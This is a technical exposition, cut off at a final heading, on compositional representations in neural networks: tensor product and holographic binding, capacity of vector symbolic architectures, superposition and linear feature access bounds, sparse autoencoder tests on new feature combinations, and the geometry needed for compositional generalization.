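In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a transformer with layers 512 units wide that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from 20 million game transcripts, without being told that there was a board. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could still recover the state of each of the 64 squares (empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent), using 192 separate directions, three per square.

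Lee and colleagues replaced the linear probes with a probe that treats squares as roles and states as fillers. It reached 99% accuracy with roles of width 52 and fillers of width 2, using 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. They then edited the state of a square by swapping one filler for another in the code. On 1,000 held-out positions, the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves for the edited board almost without error, even after several edits at once.

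Edits along the separate linear directions worked about as well, though, so this experiment doesn't favour the tensor product. Most of the saving in parameters doesn't favour it either. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two numbers per square are enough for any set of linear probes, whether or not the squares share a structure. That is 128 numbers for the board, compared with 52 × 2 = 104 for the tensor product probe. The evidence for shared structure is this further saving of about a fifth and the arrangement of the learned square vectors, which mirrors the rows and columns of the board. The network had 512 dimensions, enough to represent all 64 squares exactly, so it had little need to compress them.

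## Binding at fixed width in vector symbolic architectures

Tensor product codes grow with every level of nesting because a bound pair is wider than its parts. Vector symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, keep every vector the same width. A word, a word bound to a role and a whole sentence each take *d* numbers, so a sentence can fill a role in a larger sentence. This fixed width introduces noise, which limits how much one vector can hold.

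### Holographic reduced representations

*Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) describes the best-known version of fixed-width binding. Each item gets a vector of *d* random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. These vectors have length about 1, and any two are nearly at right angles.

To bind two vectors, Plate uses circular convolution. For vectors c and x of length three, it gives

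c ⊛ x = (c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂, c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂, c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂)

Convolution uses all nine products from the tensor product but adds them in three groups of three. The result has the same width as c and x and resembles neither of them.

To store several pairs, the network adds them. Plate's vector for "Mark ate the fish" is, apart from a scaling factor,

s = eat + agent ⊛ mark + object ⊛ fish

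To find out who ate, the network convolves s with the approximate inverse of "agent", which keeps the vector's first number in place and reverses the order of the rest. For example, the approximate inverse of (c₀, c₁, c₂) is (c₀, c₂, c₁). Convolving a vector with its approximate inverse puts the sum of its squared entries in first place and sums of unrelated products elsewhere. When *d* is large, the first number is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the result is roughly (1, 0, …, 0), and convolving any vector with (1, 0, …, 0) leaves it unchanged. The network therefore gets back "mark" plus noise, some from the imperfect inverse and some from the other terms in s. Most vectors also have an exact inverse, but it is usually longer and amplifies the noise from the other terms, as the dual vectors of the tensor product can.

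In the last step, a clean-up memory removes the noise. It stores every item the system may have to output and returns the one most similar to the noisy vector. In Plate's simulation with 512 dimensions, the vector recovered for the agent had a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul, so the memory returned Mark. For "John ate", which has no object, the best match for the object had a similarity of only 0.07, low enough to show that the role was empty.

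Convolution ignores order, so in nested structures "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" get the same vector. Plate mostly avoids this by giving each verb its own role vectors. Shuffling the entries of the two vectors differently before binding also makes order matter.

### Vectors of +1 and −1

A simpler variant fills each vector with random +1s and −1s and binds by multiplying element by element. If red is (1, 1, −1, −1) and square is (1, −1, 1, −1), a red square is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying by square again returns exactly red, because every number times itself is 1. With a second pair in the sum, the same step gives

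(red × square + blue × circle) × square = red + (blue × circle × square)

In a wide vector, the last term looks like a random string of signs and matches nothing in the clean-up memory.

A single role-filler pair unbinds perfectly. This doesn't contradict Qiu's bound, because error-free unbinding also requires a result of zero for any role the vector doesn't contain. Here, unbinding such a role gives a full-length vector of noise, and that noise enters every reading once the network adds a second pair.

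### Noise in a sum of random vectors

When a vector holds *k* such pairs, unbinding one role leaves the right filler plus *k* − 1 noise vectors. The network takes the inner product of the result with a candidate filler and divides by *d* to get a score. If the candidate is the right filler, the matching term contributes exactly 1, and each noise vector contributes an average of *d* random signs, which has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. The variances add up to (*k* − 1)/*d*, so the score is 1 with a typical error of about √(*k*/*d*). A wrong candidate scores 0 on average, with about the same error.

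With *d* = 1,000, the error is about 0.14 for 20 pairs and 0.32 for 100 pairs. Whether that is tolerable depends on the size of the dictionary, meaning the number of items *m* among which the clean-up memory must choose. The right item's reading has to beat *m* − 1 others, and with more competitors it becomes likelier that one of them gets a high reading by chance. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derived a formula for the probability of choosing correctly. For 1,000 dimensions it gives these values:

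| Pairs stored | Typical error | Correct with 100 items | Correct with 1,000 items | Correct with 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 73% | 47% | 5% |

When errors are rare, an approximation shows how the quantities trade off. To keep the probability of a wrong reading at ε, the vector needs about

d ≈ 4k ln(m / 2ε)

dimensions. The number of dimensions is proportional to the number of pairs but rises only with the logarithm of the dictionary. Making the dictionary ten times larger costs about nine more dimensions per stored pair. A wide vector can therefore draw its parts from an enormous vocabulary, as long as it holds few of them at once.

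Frady and colleagues found in simulations that convolution, element-wise multiplication and several other binding methods follow this theory. For large *k*, accuracy depends only on the dictionary size and the ratio of *d* to *k*, whatever distribution the random numbers come from.

### About half a bit per dimension

Frady and colleagues also calculated how much information about the stored items a readout recovers. Doubling both *d* and *k* leaves each reading as reliable as before and doubles the total information recovered, so capacity grows linearly with *d*. Capacity per dimension ("per neuron" in their paper) peaks at nearly 0.4 bits for a dictionary of 27 symbols and a little over 0.5 bits for large dictionaries. Earlier approximations based on Plate's work gave 0.11 to 0.15 bits.

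A network that has to recover every part of a sentence needs to operate well below the peak, because many readings at the peak are wrong. With 1,000 dimensions and a dictionary of 1,000 items, 20 pairs yield 0.2 bits per dimension with almost no errors. By the same formula, 100 pairs yield about 0.37 bits per dimension, but only 47% of the readings are correct. The yield is still higher because an answer that is right 47% of the time among 1,000 options carries a lot of information.

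Half a bit is a small amount for a number that can take many values. If the network adds just two vectors of +1s and −1s, each number in the sum is −2, 0 or 2 and has 1.5 bits of entropy, but the readout recovers only about 0.5 bits. Frady and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Adding vectors is a lossy compression, so accurate retrieval requires redundancy. The code also gives up some capacity to keep computation easy, since a weighted sum can pick out any item.

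Later work suggests that the simple readout accounts for much of the loss. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten decoding methods on sequences stored in 500 dimensions. The best methods guess all the items, subtract the most confident guesses from the sum and read the rest again, also using techniques for recovering sparse signals. They recovered 1.40 bits per dimension with a dictionary of 5 symbols and 1.26 bits with 100, so the half-bit limit comes from the simple readout rather than the code.

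But the best methods for recovering this extra information need several orders of magnitude more operations than the simple readout, and they must decode the whole structure even to recover one part. Some are also fragile. When Kleyko and colleagues capped the size of the numbers in the sum, as a network with saturating units would, plain subtraction of guesses did worse than the simple readout it was meant to improve.

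An improvement that takes less computation keeps the weighted sum but adjusts its weights for the overlaps between stored vectors. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, found that this helps when the number of positions times the dictionary size is no larger than about *d*. With 20 positions and 1,000 words, that product is 20,000, so the adjustment would help little with 1,000-dimensional vectors.

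### Guarantees and newer measurements

The theory so far assumes that noise follows a bell curve. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved bounds without that approximation, though with unspecified constants. A number of dimensions proportional to *k* times a logarithm is enough to test whether an item belongs to a set of *k* items stored by addition. This agrees with the formula above. The bound for counting exactly how many items two stored sets share is larger and grows with the product of the set sizes. For two sets of 20, it is about 20 times the bound for testing whether an item is in one set of 20.

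They also derive bounds on the number of dimensions needed to bind *n* items together. An exact linear detector for such groups needs *m*ⁿ dimensions, as many as the tensor product has. If a network only has to estimate how similar two collections of groups are, to within a fixed relative error, their bound on the dimension grows as a power of a logarithm instead. But the power is *n* + 1 and the constant in front grows faster than exponentially with *n*, so the guarantee quickly weakens as *n* grows.

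Some systems round every sum back to +1s and −1s to save memory. Rounding once, after all the vectors are added, does limited damage. With ten vectors, each number in the result agrees with the corresponding number in any one of them about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Clarkson and colleagues show that if the system instead rounds after each addition, agreement with the first vector falls to ½ + 1/2ʳ after *r* vectors. For ten vectors that is 50.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance with 1,000 dimensions. Agreement decays exponentially in the same way when a nested structure is rounded at each level.

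*Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) includes a measurement on a different task, in which a system is given the product of three vectors and must identify them. The number of combinations it could search reliably followed 10.9 × *d*^1.56, which is about 520,000 for 1,000 dimensions, or 80 candidates for each vector. This grows faster than *d* but is consistent with the linear limit on information, because identifying one of 520,000 combinations takes only 19 bits.

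### What fixed width buys and what clean-up costs

Like the tensor product, binding at fixed width lets any role take any filler, and unbinding works without training on the combination. Noise limits the number of terms in the sum, and nesting adds terms. Plate's vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" contains the vector for "Mark ate the fish" as the filler of a role, which makes five terms in all. When Plate asked directly for the agent of the inner sentence, Mark still scored highest, but only at 0.27 against 0.23 for Paul.

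Fixed width is most useful for deep structures that are mostly empty. The tensor product code for a binary tree of depth 20 takes about ten million dimensions because it sets aside dimensions for every position. A sum uses capacity only for the positions that are filled. If the vectors for positions behave like independent random ones, 1,000 dimensions can hold 20 leaves from anywhere in that tree with the error of 0.14 worked out above. The sum is useless if all million or so leaves are present.

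Cleaning up between levels reduces the noise. In Plate's example, the network can first extract the inner sentence, replace it with the clean copy from memory, and then extract its agent. Mark is then the best match, with a score of 0.62 against 0.47 for the runner-up. But this works only if the clean-up memory already contains "Mark ate the fish". Storing every possible sentence in advance would require a separate entry for each combination, which composition was supposed to avoid. Plate's alternative is to add each new chunk to the memory when the system builds it. This keeps the number of entries down but requires a memory that can learn from a single presentation.

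Even if it stores no whole sentences, the memory is much larger than the vectors it cleans. A dictionary of 1,000 items in 1,000 dimensions takes a million stored numbers. Clean-up also takes time, and Plate's simulations compared each noisy vector with every item. In *HyperSpace*, Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues (2026) found that measuring similarity and cleaning up took most of the running time in spatial tasks, so a binding method that needs less computation in theory made little difference overall. Some of this storage would be needed even without fixed width, because a network that uses tensor products must also store a vector for each word to recognise the filler it has recovered.

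### From random vectors to learned ones

These results assume random vectors, but a trained network's vectors reflect what its items have in common. Plate built some of this similarity into his example. Each person's vector was the sum of "being", "person" and a random identity vector, so any two people had an expected cosine of 2/3. This is why John came so close to Mark.

The noise calculation extends to similar fillers. If two fillers have cosine ρ, the gap between their average readings shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ, while the noise in that gap shrinks only by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Telling them apart with the same reliability therefore takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many dimensions, or three times as many for two of Plate's people. The errors also become milder, since the most likely mistake is to retrieve another person rather than a fish.

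Overlap between roles causes the same intrusion as in tensor product codes read without dual vectors, and increasing the width *d* doesn't reduce it. One other role with a cosine of 0.2 to the queried role does little harm. But if six such roles all hold the same filler, that filler's total weight is 1.2, which exceeds the correct filler's weight of 1.

Learning could in principle find vectors that interfere less than random ones. Frady and colleagues tested this with a recurrent network of 1,000 units that had to recall symbols from earlier in a sequence. They trained the symbols' vectors and the readout, but not the random recurrent weights that marked position. Accuracy rose to the level predicted for random vectors and no further, and prolonged training sometimes reduced it when the network held many symbols. But their sequences were random, so training had no regularities to exploit.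 In language, a role usually accepts only some words, and a readout restricted to those words has fewer candidates to compare. In the table above, cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 100 raises accuracy for 100 pairs from 47% to 73%. Such a restriction would reduce accuracy if it excluded a correct filler merely because that filler had never appeared in the role during training.

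## Packing many features into few dimensions and reading them back

Random vectors give a baseline for how many features a layer can hold, but in an ordinary network training determines the directions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely, to see whether superposition would appear without anyone designing it in. Most later work on packing starts from these toy models.

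### The toy models of 2022

The input is a list x of *m* feature values. Each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *d* numbers, with *d* smaller than *m*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network stores and reads feature i using the same direction, column i of the matrix W. Training adjusts W and the constants b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, weighting errors on some features more heavily than others.

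Without the ReLU, the network stores only the *d* most important features. Adding the ReLU changes little when most features are active in most inputs, but as features become sparser, the network begins to store more than *d*. It first puts pairs of features in exactly opposite directions, and with greater sparsity it arranges them in other regular shapes. For example, five equally important features that are each active 5% of the time form a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

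Elhage and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. When features are sparse, most inputs with any active features have only one, so the training error depends mainly on those inputs. With one feature active, the ReLU removes any negative readings for the others, and a negative constant in b lets it remove small positive ones too.

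Shi and colleagues calculate the error exactly for a very small case, in which two on-off features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. Each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other. If the network stores only one feature and always reports the other as absent, the average squared error is 0.01. Storing both reduces it to 0.0002, because errors occur only in the rare case when both features are active and their directions cancel, as in the earlier example of "red" and "circle".

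Real features are not independent, which changes how a network arranges them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With few dimensions, or with a penalty on large weights, words that often occur together got similar directions. The presence of "December" then raised the reading for "Christmas", so the interference helped. They note that this interference is less well suited to data whose correlations differ from those in training, as they do for a new combination of features.

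### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear access means a weighted sum of the activations also recovers each feature's value to within some error ε. In the one-dimensional example, the features have linear representation but not linear access. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each of the two features, no matter how rarely they occur together, while the ReLU readout explains 99%.

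Compressed sensing gives the number of dimensions needed when the readout can be any nonlinear procedure. When *m* exceeds *d*, many lists of feature values produce the same activation vector. A standard method chooses the list whose values have the smallest total size, which favours lists with few active features. In the earlier example, "red", "circle" and "furry" have directions 120° apart, so a red circle produces the same vector as 1 + t of red, 1 + t of circle and t of furry, for any t. If features can't be negative, the total is smallest at t = 0, which gives red and circle at full strength, whereas weighted sums gave only ½ for each.

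In the mid-2000s Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that, with suitable directions, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every list of *m* features with at most *k* active.

Linear access takes more. Garg and colleagues prove that if one set of linear probes must work for every combination of *k* features, then

- order *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and
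- order (*k*² / log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are necessary.

For a fixed *k*, the number of features can still grow exponentially with *d*. The extra cost comes from features that are active together.

The proof that order *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each feature gets a vector of *d* random signs, scaled to length 1, which serves as both its representation vector and its probe. Such vectors usually overlap only slightly, and with this many dimensions the overlap is below ε/*k* for every pair. At most *k* features are active, and each adds less than ε/*k* of error to any reading, so the total error stays below ε.

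The proof of the lower bound uses a table with a row for each feature's probe and a column for each feature, where each entry is the probe's response to the feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table has rank at most *d* because its entries are inner products of *d*-dimensional vectors. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with 1s on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *d* is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/*k*.

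Turán's theorem from graph theory then shows that such pairs are common enough for some probe to respond this strongly to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when these *k* features are active together. The probe may still read correctly when only one of them is active.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't lower this bound, because if a ReLU can separate the inputs with a feature from those without it, a threshold on the weighted sum can too.

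### Probes and representation vectors

Both proofs require each feature's probe to respond only weakly to other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors themselves may overlap, just as overlapping roles in a tensor product can still be read exactly with their dual vectors.

With more features than dimensions, the probes can't all give exact readings, but they can still work when the representation vectors overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues start from vectors that are nearly at right angles, then add one fixed vector to every representation vector and a second fixed vector to every probe. The two added vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to all the original vectors. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and the probes still work. The cosine between two representation vectors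 therefore doesn't determine whether their features interfere.

With this freedom, the probes become about three times as long, so they amplify noise, and the number of dimensions the proof requires rises steeply. If every vector must have length 1 and the error must be close to zero, the freedom disappears, because each feature's probe has to match its own representation vector and different features need directions nearly at right angles.

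### How many dimensions this takes

With a million features, 10 active at once, and the unstated constants in the bounds set to 1, nonlinear recovery takes about 115 dimensions and linear access takes at least 500. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with 100 active features, for which the same formulas give about 920 and 20,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that a typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear access.

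The figure of 20,000 is only an illustration, because the theorem doesn't cover this case. Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound for errors ε above √5 × *k*^1.5 / √*m*. With 10 active features that is 0.07, which is a reasonable tolerance. With 100 it is 2.24. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, so a readout that always answers 0 is never wrong by more than 1 and meets that tolerance without using any dimensions. (Their version for on-off features requires only that *k* be less than √*m*, which is true here, but its proof appears to need *m* above about 4*k*³, or four million.)

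The bound also applies to readouts that must succeed on every combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that order *k* log *m* dimensions are enough if the directions are random and a linear readout only has to succeed with high probability on any one combination chosen in advance. This is the same order as for sums of random vectors.

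The table includes the constants, which makes the comparison more realistic. It assumes a million features and no noise, and the linear rows allow an error of up to ½ so that a threshold can separate present features from absent ones. The first row uses 2*k* ln(*m*/*k*) because recovery began at about that many dimensions in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with up to 200 features. The other rows use the formulas in the proofs, which give enough dimensions but may not give the fewest possible.

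| Readout | Dimensions for 10 active features | Dimensions for 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, every combination | 230 | 1,800 |
| Linear, any one combination with 99% probability | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Linear, every combination | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The last entry is larger than the number of features, so it would be cheaper to give each feature its own dimension.

If a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million features as random directions, the features can be read reliably when 10 are active but not when 100 are. With 100 active, the typical error of a reading is about 0.16, so a threshold of ½ would give about 700 false positives. The contrast that Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw is therefore plausible for random directions, although the theorem they cite doesn't establish it.

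Thresholds are useful on typical inputs even though they don't lower the worst-case bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves that, for *d*² features with random directions, a threshold at ½ almost always recovers a random set of *k* active features exactly, provided *k* stays below order *d*/log *d*. The weighted sums themselves can't be exact. With 1,000 dimensions, a million features and five active, any linear readout that gives each feature full weight has a typical error of at least 0.05, but an error of that size is too small to move a sum across the threshold.

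If feature directions are random, a new combination can be read back as reliably as a familiar one, because the directions don't depend on which features occur together. Training introduces this dependence. In the toy models, features could share a dimension in opposite directions because they were rarely active together, and in the Wikipedia experiment, words that occurred together got similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network has to read without the usual help from "December". The guarantee for a typical combination therefore doesn't apply to new combinations in a trained network.

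### Tests on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested several readouts on feature combinations withheld from training. They generated the features themselves and mixed them with a random matrix, so they knew the true directions. In one small case, three features shared two dimensions. The training data paired feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and the test data paired feature 1 with feature 3.

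The larger experiments had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at once. The task was to decide whether feature 1 had a value above 0.5, and guessing would be right half the time. During training, feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the list, and in the test it occurred only with features from the other half. A readout could do well in training by relying on which other features were active, but this would fail in the test.

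They compared linear probes with two other kinds of readout:

- A **sparse autoencoder** is a network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active units. Its weights contain a learned direction for each unit, and the set of these directions is called a dictionary. It estimates all the feature values in a single pass, usually with weighted sums followed by a ReLU.
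- **Sparse inference** solves a new problem for each input. It starts with all features at zero, compares the activations this would produce with the real ones, adjusts every feature to reduce the difference, shrinks small values to zero and repeats. It needs a dictionary, which can be the true one or a learned one.

Sparse inference with the true dictionary was right about 97% of the time on new combinations at every size tested, so the packed activations still contained the information. Linear probes reached 83% with up to 500 features, and 68% with 100 features in 47 dimensions. Both results are well above chance but far below what the activations allow. The sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over the probes, and did worse in the 47-dimensional setting. More training data didn't close the gap.

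To test whether the dictionary or the inference step was at fault, the researchers kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its single pass with sparse inference. They scored how closely the recovered features tracked the true ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The autoencoders' dictionaries scored between about 0.15 and 0.4 with or without sparse inference, while sparse inference with a dictionary learned by an older method scored 0.75 to 0.95. The autoencoders had learned the wrong directions, which better inference couldn't correct. One type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of units active, learned good directions for 100 features but lost this advantage with thousands.

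The older method reached 92% on new combinations with 500 features or fewer, but with 5,000 its directions were about as poor as the autoencoders'. Its scores on familiar and new combinations fell together, so the problem at that size was finding the features rather than recombining them.

Vompa suggests that autoencoders fail on new combinations because a single pass of weighted sums has only linear access to the features. The replacement test indicates that the dictionary is the main problem, but it doesn't rule out the single pass as a cause, since no inference method works well when the dictionary's directions are wrong. In the three-feature case, an autoencoder with a larger encoder reconstructed the familiar pairs almost perfectly but still assigned every example of the new pair to pairs it had seen.

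Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about learned dictionaries. They prove, under assumptions about the data and the training, that larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common ones. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. This suggests that many learned features don't depend on the dictionary's size. It can't show that they are the model's true features, because nobody has a list of those to compare them with. The basic version of the theory also assumes that for any two features, the data include inputs with each one but not the other.

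Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse inference on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, for tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story. On Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.4% with sparse inference and a learned dictionary, and 92.2% with either raw activations or a sparse autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 95.8% with sparse inference, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with the autoencoder. The method works with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but it beat raw activations by only 0.2 percentage points on each model. None of these tests involved new combinations of concepts because, the researchers explain, no public benchmark withholds known combinations from natural text.

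### What the next layer can supply

These results suggest that packing need not harm composition. If inputs are sparse, noise is low and the decoder is good, a network can read new combinations from packed features as reliably as familiar ones, as in the 97% result. But the network has to meet those conditions itself, and the layer that reads the features controls only some of them.

The number of active features, *k*, depends on the input and on what earlier layers extract from it, and researchers don't know its value for real language models. This matters because the number of dimensions needed grows at least linearly with *k*, but only logarithmically with the total number of features, *m*.

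The next layer can remove some noise by using a ReLU with a negative bias, which sets small unwanted readings to zero but lets larger errors through. The tolerable noise level falls slowly as the number of features *m* grows. In Vompa's analysis it shrinks as 1/√(log *m*), so going from a thousand features to a million lowers it by less than a third.

A single layer can decode features using weighted sums, constants and a ReLU, which together give linear access with a threshold. This is good enough for typical combinations with few active features. Decoding with a layer is also easier than reading out every feature because, as Garg and colleagues point out, a layer has only as many probes as neurons. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, a layer with 4,096 probes would make about three false detections, compared with 700 for a readout of all million features.

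One layer can't carry out sparse inference, but several might. Each step of the inference consists of weighted sums and a threshold. The standard method takes 100 or more steps, while a version with trained weights needs only 10 to 20. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement procedures of this kind, though the proof doesn't show that trained transformers do so. The usual procedure also keeps an estimate for every feature at every step, which for a million features would take far more units than a layer has.

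The next layer has an advantage over a sparse autoencoder because it trains together with the layer it reads and doesn't have to find the feature directions afterwards. The autoencoders' failures are therefore mainly evidence about how well researchers can inspect a network. The linear probe is a closer model of a unit in the next layer, because such a unit also learns its weights from the combinations in the training data and can come to rely on other features that usually occur with the one it reads. Joint training could correct this by also moving the feature directions, but only if the training data contain enough different combinations to expose the error.

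## The geometry that generalizing to new combinations requires

Training can move feature directions, so it matters which arrangement of them would let a readout handle combinations it was not trained on. Uselis and colleagues assume that a network generalizes to every combination on their grid, and derive what structure its code must have.

In their setting, each image has *c* concepts, such as colour and shape, and each concept takes exactly one of *v* values. An encoder turns the image into a vector. A linear readout then computes a score for every value and picks the highest-scoring value for each concept. When a concept has only two values, this is equivalent to comparing one weighted sum to a threshold, so a flat boundary separates the two values.

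### Three requirements

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents two colours and two shapes, with the blue square at (0, 0). Changing blue to red adds (2, 0), and changing square to circle adds (*s*, 2), where *s* sets how far the shape direction leans towards the colour direction. The readout trains on any three of the four combinations and must generalize to the fourth.

Divisibility requires every combination to have a region of the space where the readout would give the right answer. A one-dimensional layer can't meet this requirement, because a colour threshold and a shape threshold cut a line into only three pieces. In two dimensions, two crossing lines make the four regions needed.

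Transferability requires a readout trained on any permitted training set to classify every combination correctly. The geometry with *s* = 1.5 does not meet this requirement. If training leaves out the blue circle, the colour boundary with the widest margin is the line x = 1, halfway between the blue square at (0, 0) and the red square at (2, 0). The blue circle, at (1.5, 2), falls on the red side. A slanted boundary would classify all four combinations correctly, but the three training examples give no reason to choose it.

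Stability requires the readout to predict the same probabilities for any image, whichever permitted training set it learned from. With *s* = 0.5, the blue circle moves to (0.5, 2), on the correct side of the boundary x = 1. But if training leaves out the red circle instead, the boundary becomes y = 4x − 4. Both readouts classify all four combinations correctly, but they classify a purplish circle at (1.2, 2) differently.

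With *s* = 0 the four points form a rectangle. Every training set then gives the colour boundary x = 1, and the code meets all three requirements.

### The theorem and its converse

The theorem covers concepts with two values, linear readouts and gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. The requirements must hold either for every training set of 2ᶜ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the grid, or for every training set made of one anchor combination and the *c* combinations that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively. For two concepts, both kinds of set consist of any three of the four combinations.

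If the three requirements hold, the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector per concept (a linear factorization). The difference between a concept's two vectors is also perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept. The shape in the example must therefore be a rectangle, and with more concepts it becomes a box.

The proof relies on a result from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this kind of loss converges in direction to the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides.

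Suppose training leaves out the red circle. The red square is then the only red example, so it is as far from the colour boundary as the nearest blue example, and so no farther than the blue square. If training leaves out the blue circle instead, the blue square is the only blue example and is no farther than the red square. Stability makes the boundary the same in both cases, so the two squares are equally far from it. Repeating the comparison with the other training sets shows that all four points are the same distance from the boundary. The red points therefore lie on one line parallel to the boundary and the blue points on another.

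The last step is to show that the parallelogram doesn't lean. A max-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest segment between the two classes. When the red square is the only red example, this segment runs straight across from it to a point between the blue square and the blue circle. When the blue square is the only blue example, the segment runs straight across from it to a point between the red square and the red circle. If the parallelogram leaned, one of these segments would land outside the required range. So the blue square is directly opposite the red square, and changing the colour moves a point straight across the boundary by the same amount for either shape. Uselis and colleagues prove this algebraically for any number of concepts. They write each landing point as a weighted average of training examples and show that the unwanted weights add up to zero. Since weights can't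 be negative, each unwanted weight is zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that on separable data, the readout's weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. The probabilities therefore depend on when training stops, which makes exact agreement between them a difficult requirement. The proof avoids this problem by comparing max-margin readouts at a fixed scale. The argument above requires only that every training set give the same boundary.

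The converse also holds for two-valued concepts. If the code is a sum with orthogonal differences, gradient descent on any permitted training set gives the same readout, which is correct on the whole grid. The vector between any red example and any blue example is the colour difference plus differences in other concepts, which are at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the distance is shortest when the two examples differ only in colour. Every permitted training set contains such a pair, because the grid splits into 2ᶜ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in colour, and a set of 2ᶜ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must include both members of at least one. The boundary always falls halfway between the two members of such a pair.

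### How many dimensions concepts need

Uselis and colleagues also prove that *d* must be at least *c*. This bound is more robust than the theorem because it assumes only that linear readouts classify every combination correctly, however they were trained. With *c* two-valued concepts, the readouts' *c* boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᶜ regions, which is impossible in fewer than *c* dimensions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts need eight. Ten boundaries in nine dimensions make at most 1,023 regions, but ten concepts need 1,024.

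The bound doesn't depend on *v* because a concept's values can all lie along one line, with value *j* at position *j*. If x is an image's position on that line, the score 2*j*x − *j*² is highest for the nearest value, so a linear readout picks the right one.

Ten concepts with 20 values each have 20¹⁰ combinations, about ten trillion, but a code that sums one part vector per concept needs only 200 part vectors. Adding a value to one concept adds one vector and 512 billion combinations. The codes for one combination and the 190 that differ from it in a single concept are enough to determine every part vector, apart from shifts that cancel in the sum. With more than two values per concept, though, the theorem no longer guarantees that gradient descent will find readouts that work on the whole grid.

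Ten dimensions are enough for these concepts, but they put neighbouring values close together. At the other extreme is an idealized readout that allows only two scores, one for the value that is present and one for every value that is absent. Uselis and colleagues prove that this takes 1 + *c*(*v* − 1) dimensions, or 191 here. The 200 rows of scores contain nine redundancies, because within each concept the scores always add up to the same total. (One dimension fewer is enough if that total is zero.)

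In experiments that optimized the vectors directly, without an encoder, they looked for the smallest layer that reached 99% accuracy per concept. Ordinary cross-entropy needed close to *c* dimensions. Binary cross-entropy, which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value, usually needed about 2*c*. Normalizing all vectors to the same length, as many vision models do, added about one dimension. The 2*c* figure makes sense geometrically. No single threshold can separate a value in the middle of a line from those on both sides, but if the values lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

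The table compares these layouts for ten concepts with 20 values, when no part vector is longer than 1.

| Layout of each concept's values | Dimensions in total | Distance between nearest values |
|---|---|---|
| Along a line | 10 | 0.11 |
| Around a circle | 20 | 0.31 |
| All equally far apart | 190 | 1.45 |

More values are therefore free in dimensions only if the readout can tolerate finer distinctions.

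### Why sparse features seem to escape the limit

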